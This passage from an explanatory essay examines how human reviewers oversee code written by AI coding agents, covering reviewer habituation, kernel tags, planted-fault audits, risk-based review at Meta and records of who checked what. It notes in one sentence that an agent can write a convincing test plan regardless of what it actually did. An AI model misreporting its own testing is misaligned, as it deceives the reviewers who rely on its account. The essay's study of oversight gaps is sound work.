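Slightly fewer faulty changes get through than before if the agent has improved, but almost three times as many do if the reviewer has relaxed. In both cases comments fall by 19%, from 72 to 58, which is close to the 22% fall in the data. The fall in comments therefore adds little evidence for habituation beyond what the rise in approvals provides. This example is simpler than real reviews, many of which neither approve a change nor find a fault in it.

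Yu and colleagues have better evidence from a statistical test that compared the effects of a reviewer's experience and the date. Experience predicted approval, and the date hardly did. If the agents had been improving steadily, the date should have mattered. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. All the main agents also received updates in 2025, and the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code.

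A September follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), makes habituation look somewhat less likely. Yu, Liu and Zhang studied the wording of the same reviewers' comments, expecting it to become vaguer and more repetitive, but found no significant decline in variety, technical detail or practical suggestions. The average length was 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. Reviewers were apparently writing fewer comments but putting no less effort into each. This doesn't rule out habituation, because a reviewer who skims can still write a good comment about whatever they happen to notice.

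Workload may also explain part of the change. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that reviewers had longer queues. In the Carnegie Mellon theory, a heavier load makes reviews shallower and reduces the reviewer's motivation. A tired reviewer could therefore approve more changes without trusting agents any more than before.

The apparent conflict with the Carnegie Mellon records is easier to resolve, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how often repeat reviewers approved one. Reviews can become more common and more lenient at the same time. The periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025, soon after unreviewed merges began to fall.

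### Why scepticism may not last

An agent's hundredth change looks as tidy as its first, but a reviewer's scepticism probably fades unless some of the changes fail. After many changes with no visible trouble, the reviewer has good reason to relax a little, but may relax too far because the faults they missed haven't surfaced yet. The people who checked boards after a robot in the circuit-board experiment may have relaxed in the same way.

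The survey by Rahman and colleagues gives only weak evidence of such a decline. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests reported a slightly smaller difference in trust between AI and human authors, but the association was weak and did not hold in every test. Most very experienced reviewers still said they trusted AI-written changes less.

More reliable agents could make scepticism harder to maintain. If an agent leaves a fault in one change out of five, a reviewer who reads ten changes a week will often be reminded to be careful. If it leaves one in a hundred, the reviewer may go ten weeks without finding anything. Relaxing is then partly justified, because there are fewer faults to catch. But if the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 20%, the escaped faults fall only from 4 per 100 changes to 0.8, when they would have fallen to 0.2 had the catch rate stayed the same.

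## Ways to keep both sides responsible, and how well they work

The author relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes, while the reviewer assumes the author has tested the change. Most remedies address only one of these assumptions, and a few strengthen the other.

### Stating who tested and who read

Phabricator, the review tool that Meta uses, has a field for a test plan, where the author lists what they checked. A team can refuse changes without a test plan. If the plan for the free-delivery change doesn't mention a voucher, the reviewer can ask the author to test one.

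A test plan mainly helps on the reviewer's side, because the reviewer can read what the author tested instead of assuming it. It may also make the author test more, since an empty plan is embarrassing. But in Varian's model, an author gains by doing little if the reviewer can see this and will make up the difference. An author who writes "not tested" is being honest but still leaves the testing to the reviewer, so the plan helps only if reviewers send such changes back.

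There is little evidence that test plans work. The closest evidence is SmartBear's finding about authors who explained their changes in writing, which might only show that those authors were careful. Authors can reduce a plan to "ran the tests". An AI agent can write a convincing plan regardless of what it has done, so a plan for an agent's change needs to include the commands it ran and their output, as Willison recommends.

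Developers of the kernel, the central program of Linux, separate the duties more formally. They email each other changes, called patches, and maintainers decide what to accept into their parts of the kernel. People vouch for a patch by adding a tag, which is a line with their name. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines what each tag means.

| Tag | What the person asserts | What remains open |
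|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | They wrote the patch or have the right to pass it on | Whether anyone ran it |
| Tested-by | They tested it successfully in some environment | Which cases they tried |
| Reviewed-by | They did a technical review, raised any concerns, and know of no problem that should keep it out | Whether it works, since they give no warranty of that |
| Acked-by | They have at least reviewed it and accept it, perhaps only in part | How closely they looked |

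Linux kernel tags such as Reviewed-by, Tested-by and Acked-by separate assertions that an approval button combines. If a patch has a Reviewed-by tag but no Tested-by tag, the maintainer knows that no named tester has vouched for running it. In a 2007 discussion on the Linux Kernel Mailing List, one developer valued Tested-by above Acked-by because it is "empirical", while someone who gives an Acked-by "may not have read beyond the changelog". The developer added that, ideally, every patch would be both tested and reviewed.

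Under the kernel's rules, if a patch has changed substantially since it was checked, its author should also remove tags that may no longer apply.

Tags can still encourage the reliance they are meant to expose. In the thread that began with Kozlowski's *Stop false review statements* (2026), the kernel developer Laurent Pinchart observed that maintainers treat some people's Reviewed-by tags as "a sign you don't even have to look at a patch". That may be reasonable if the reviewer has a good record, but the maintainer is then relying on the reviewer, who may in turn be relying on the author.

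### Hiding the author's name

If reviewers don't know who wrote a change, they can't check it less carefully on the strength of the author's reputation. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested anonymous review at Google in 2019, in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. They were mainly concerned with bias against authors, such as gender bias, but reputation can also bias a reviewer in an author's favour.

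Volunteers installed a browser extension that removed the author's name from the review tool and from related emails. After approving a change, they guessed who had written it. 300 engineers reported on 5,217 such reviews, and a randomly assigned control group of 95 reported on 1,935 reviews with names visible.

In ordinary reviews, the engineers identified the author 77% of the time, usually from the part of the code or the kind of change. They identified only 5% of authors in "readability" reviews, for which Google randomly picks a specialist in the programming language. An author's good reputation is unlikely to influence a specialist from elsewhere in the company, but that specialist may also know too little about the shop to think of vouchers.

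Hiding authors' names did not significantly affect the time engineers spent on reviews (p = .346). Google also reversed the anonymously reviewed changes about as often as those the same engineers reviewed just before and after the experiment. But the experiment was a weak test of whether an author's reputation makes reviewers careless, because most of them knew who the author was anyway. Reversals are also a crude measure, since engineers often fix a fault later instead of reversing the change.

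Even perfect anonymity would not solve the whole problem. In Marold's monitoring experiment, people relaxed with a partner they knew nothing about, so a reviewer may assume that an unknown author has tested the change. Authors who expect to stay anonymous could also take less care. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend revealing the author's name immediately after the review, which would preserve most of the author's incentive to avoid embarrassment.

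Reviewers sometimes need the author's name sooner. In 47 reviews, engineers used the extension's button to reveal it. Some wanted background that the change didn't explain, and others had to check that the author was allowed to make the change. When an agent has written the code, hiding the invoker's name would also hide the person best placed to say what has been tested.

### Planting faults to measure reviewers

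Airports use threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect weapons, which almost never appear in bags. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags it, the system displays a message that it was a test. If the screener misses it, the system displays a message that they missed it.

A software team could do something similar by adding a fault to a copy of a change and sending the copy for review. The review tool would prevent anyone from merging the copy, and would reveal the fault once the reviewer had approved or rejected the change. This addresses only the reviewer's side of the problem. It gives reviewers the individual feedback that improved performance in the monitoring experiments, and it lets the team count missed faults, which it can't do from ordinary review records.

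Planting faults could also counteract habituation. If a team planted a fault in one of every 20 changes, a reviewer who examines ten changes a week would encounter one about every two weeks, no matter how reliable the agent was.

At that rate, the reviewer would see 26 planted faults a year. With a true catch rate of 60%, chance alone could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from about 41% to 79%. Pooling ten similar reviewers narrows the range to roughly 54% to 66%. Planted faults can therefore show whether a team's catch rate is falling, but differences between individual reviewers' scores would mostly be due to chance, so a manager couldn't use them to rank people reliably.

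The measurement also depends on realistic faults. Reviewers may learn to recognise artificial ones, and whoever plants the faults can test for a voucher problem only if they have thought of it. Consent matters too. In 2021 the Linux kernel's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed patches without warning to study the review process. A company can at least tell its reviewers that some changes will be tests.

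### Spending attention on the riskiest changes

A reviewer with too many changes could read them all quickly or focus on those most likely to fail. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach at Meta in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*.

A language model there estimates how likely each change is to cause a production incident. If a change is among the riskiest 5%, the review tool shows a warning, highlights suspicious lines and assigns an extra reviewer. The author can clear the warning by getting approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a safe way to undo the change. An author who tries to merge without doing either sees a dialog asking for a reason, but can still merge.

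The first experiment randomly applied this process to about half of 15,794 high-risk changes over five weeks. The table shows the differences from Meta's normal process.

| Measure | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Changes the author abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version scored below the risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Comments | +6.2% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Reviewers' active viewing time | +1.0% |
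| Time from publication to merge | +0.5% |

These results suggest that the process affected both sides. Authors revised or abandoned more changes, and reviewers commented more, with almost no delay. However, the experiment didn't count incidents. Authors could clear the warning by getting the score below the threshold, so a lower score may not mean the change was safer. They could also resubmit an abandoned change in smaller pieces.

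The 1% increase in viewing time from assigning another person is hard to interpret because Paraspatki and colleagues define viewing time only as the active time that reviewers spent on the change. If it is the total for all reviewers, either the additional reviewers barely looked or the others looked less. If it is an average per reviewer, the total may have risen much more.

Engineers complained that the system often chose the wrong person, so Meta built a new recommender and compared it with the old one on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. The people it recommended left 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes. The total number of comments did not rise significantly (p = .18), and neither did the share of changes that ended below the threshold (p = .59). The new system chose people who were more willing to review, but the experiment doesn't show that they found more faults.

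The new recommender also tends to choose people who know the author. More than half of the score used to train it reflects past contact, such as how long a candidate has spent looking at the author's changes. Someone with that history understands the work better, but also has the most reason to trust the author.

Author and reviewer may also come to rely on risk scores and be less careful when no warning appears, even though a score is only an estimated probability. For example, a score based on the code of Atlassian's deletion script would not have revealed that the list of IDs was wrong.

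### Making a person answer for an agent's change

Several projects require a named person to take responsibility for code that an AI tool has written. The LLVM compiler project treats the contributor as the author and requires them to read machine-generated code before asking anyone else to review it. The Linux kernel's policy on coding assistants makes the human submitter responsible for the contribution and forbids agents from adding a Signed-off-by tag. The kernel documentation's *submitting patches* page has also mentioned an Assisted-by tag, which discloses the use of such tools, since April 2026, according to the page's history.

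These policies address the author's side by giving the invoker an author's duties, so an approver who sees a colleague's name can expect that person to have read the code. But reading the code doesn't test it, and a Signed-off-by line certifies only the right to submit a patch, so an invoker can follow the letter of these rules without placing a test order with a voucher.

A dispute in May 2026 raised the same question about reviewers. Sashiko, an AI review system, had given a patch a Reviewed-by tag, and the kernel developer Krzysztof Kozlowski objected that a tool cannot make such a statement. He estimated that 80–90% of its findings were false alarms, while Guenter Roeck, a maintainer, estimated that 80–90% were correct. Roeck had seen Sashiko find real bugs in patches that people had already tagged Reviewed-by, and he trusted its reviews "significantly more than human reviews".

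Kozlowski then proposed a rule that only "a person with known identity" may give the tag, arguing in the patch that tools "cannot take responsibility for the review". Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the patch on 25 May.

The rule restricts who may sign but sets no standard for how well they must check. In the discussion, Vlastimil Babka supported reserving the tag for people "whether they use a tool or not" (quoted in Brown, 2026). A person may therefore run Sashiko, get no warnings and add the tag after only a brief look. If Roeck is right about Sashiko, such a review could catch more bugs than an unaided human one. But the maintainer who reads the tag can't tell which kind of review took place.

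Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, found that when someone asks GitHub's Copilot agent to create a pull request, that person's approval cannot satisfy a required review. This prevents the same person from acting as both author and independent reviewer if the team requires approvals, but it doesn't make either the requester or the approver test the program.

A company could go further and require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Senior engineers may think of cases that a junior invoker would miss, but there are few of them, so each would have less time per change. The rule could also make invokers less careful. If a production fault is worse for them than a reviewer's comment, a better reviewer gives them less reason to test.

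### Matching duties to records

People can be held to these duties only if someone can tell whether they have fulfilled them. Farrag and Saber examined 121 archived items, mainly the documentation of four coding agents and the terms of seven providers. For each of nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the result, they looked for who may act, who must check, who answers for the outcome and what record remains.

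The next table draws on their findings for GitHub's Copilot agent. Its last column follows from their conclusion that no documented record shows whether anyone did the required check.

| Step | Control or duty | Record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | The agent works for a named invoker | A signed commit with the agent as author, the invoker as co-author and a link to the session log | Whether the invoker read or ran it |
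| Reviewing | GitHub advises a thorough review | A comment, if the reviewer submits one | What a silent reviewer examined |
| Approving | Someone other than the invoker approves, if the team requires it | An audit-log entry, kept for 180 days | What the approver checked |
| Merging | A person decides to merge | A merge event | Whether anyone tested the final version |
| Deploying | Named reviewers approve, if the team sets this up | An approval for that environment | What they knew about the change |

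An enforced step can achieve little. For example, automated checks on the agent's pull requests don't run by default until a person with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises reading the code first, but the button works the same way whether or not the person has read it.

GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate AI output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in the large-customer documents they searched. None of the 18 policy documents they collected ties responsibility to a particular step, such as a review or a merge. So after a failure, a company may know who was responsible for the output but not whether that person did the required check.

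The study covers what companies publish, not what teams do, and a reader can easily miss a sentence in so much documentation. Later readers refuted five of the eight specific claims that something was undocumented. The broader finding about missing records held up in two further readings, but a team could fill part of the gap by adding its own records, such as a test plan with output or a Tested-by tag.

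### Responsibility without control

Naming the reviewer as the safeguard might give people someone to blame without preventing any harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

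An approver of agents' changes could easily end up in this position. In the earlier example, agents tripled the number of changes, and an approver who had 20 minutes per change missed 79% of the faults. Doubling the penalty for a missed fault would not give the approver more time, and a manager who set the number of changes could still blame the approver for every failure.

Farrag and Saber add that the approver's control may depend on how a team configures its tools, regardless of the approver's skill or attention. Their documents describe 15 mechanisms that hold up work until a check takes place, but people can switch off, avoid or get permission to bypass 13 of them. Farrag and Saber also cite work by Romanchuk and Bondar on "ritual review", in which the decision to approve or reject no longer depends on understanding the change.

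Defenders of named responsibility can reply that people look harder when they know the job is theirs. Individual feedback removed much or all of the loafing in the monitoring experiments, and auditors who expected to justify their work generally put in more effort. If nobody has to answer for a change, the author and reviewer can each leave the checking to the other. Developers also seem to expect a person to remain answerable. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and several said that human review would remain essential, partly for legal reasons.

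The experiments support this reply only where trying harder can improve the result. Participants who monitored a machine could check more items if they tried harder. Tan and Kao's auditors improved on difficult tasks only if they had the necessary knowledge. An approver likewise needs enough time, a way to find out what the agent did, and the power to stop the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes control a condition of responsibility, and distinguishes reviews that only record a rejection from gates that block the change. By that standard, Meta's additional reviewer should not be held responsible for a change that the author merged over the reviewer's objection.

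Blaming only the reviewer also gives the author less reason to be careful, because the author then faces fewer consequences for a production fault. A better division, suggested by Wittman's rule from accident law, would hold the author responsible for skipping an easy test even when the reviewer catches the fault, and the reviewer responsible for approving a change without doing the review they claimed to have done. A team can't apply this rule unless it records both duties.

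### Dropping human review of low-risk changes

Teams can also skip human review for changes where it adds little. An author who knows that nobody else will check a change can't rely on a reviewer to catch mistakes, and reviewers have more time for the other changes.

Many projects already do this for routine updates to the outside software they use. A bot proposes the new version, and another program merges it if it meets rules a person has written, such as that the update is minor and the tests pass. Cursor, an AI coding product, extends the idea to other code. According to Farrag and Saber, a team sets its approval criteria and a maximum level of risk, and Cursor's agent assesses each pull request. The agent can approve those below the limit unless an AI reviewer has found something that needs a person's attention.

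Concentrating review on the riskiest changes can catch more faults in the same time. Suppose 100 changes contain ten faults, eight of them in the riskiest 20 changes. Reviewers have 20 hours, and each hour spent on a change halves the share of its faults that they miss. If they spend 12 minutes on every change, they miss about 8.7 faults. If they spend an hour on each of the riskiest 20 and skip the rest, they miss six: four in the risky changes and two in the others.

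The risk score doesn't have to be very good. On these assumptions, concentrating on 20% of the changes helps if they contain more than about 26% of the faults. Losing the reviewer could make authors less careful, but low-risk changes would have to contain 4.7 faults instead of two before the advantage disappeared. But the calculation treats all faults as equally harmful, and a team may not want to risk a rare fault that could delete customers' data.

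Dropping review suits teams that repair their own production faults much better than teams that pass them to someone else, because authors have more reason to test when their own team has to fix the faults.

Measured results are scarce. Meta reports that its risk model let it lift major bans on merging during sensitive periods with minimal harm, but changes merged in those periods still went through review. Farrag and Saber cite a study in which 2,904 JavaScript projects accepted 65% of the security updates proposed by the bot Dependabot. Automatic approval would have been wrong for some of the rest, though newer updates may have replaced many of them.

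They also cite research by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, in which components with little participation in review had more defects after release. This is evidence against dropping review, but it isn't decisive, because the neglected components may have had other problems. The research also didn't look separately at changes that a team had deliberately classified as low-risk.

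Roeck's experience suggests that AI reviewers could replace some of the lost scrutiny. But an agent that forgot about vouchers might overlook them again as a reviewer, a danger that one of Dorner and colleagues' respondents also raised. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping people at the main decision points. It cites a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor problems but no additional serious ones.

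The main benefit of dropping review depends on everyone knowing that changes are no longer reviewed. Farrag and Saber found that an approval by Cursor's agent leaves the same kind of record as a person's, and they found no documentation that GitHub would mark it as an agent's. A colleague who sees that approval may assume that somebody has read the change. The team would then rely on the approval as it would under a two-person rule, even though only one person, or nobody, had checked the change.

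Some organisations can't drop human review however good the risk scores become. The highest level of the SLSA standard requires two trusted humans, partly to stop malicious changes, and a malicious author would try to make a change look low-risk. An author who only wants to avoid a delay has the same incentive, and could split a large change into small ones that each stay below the limit.
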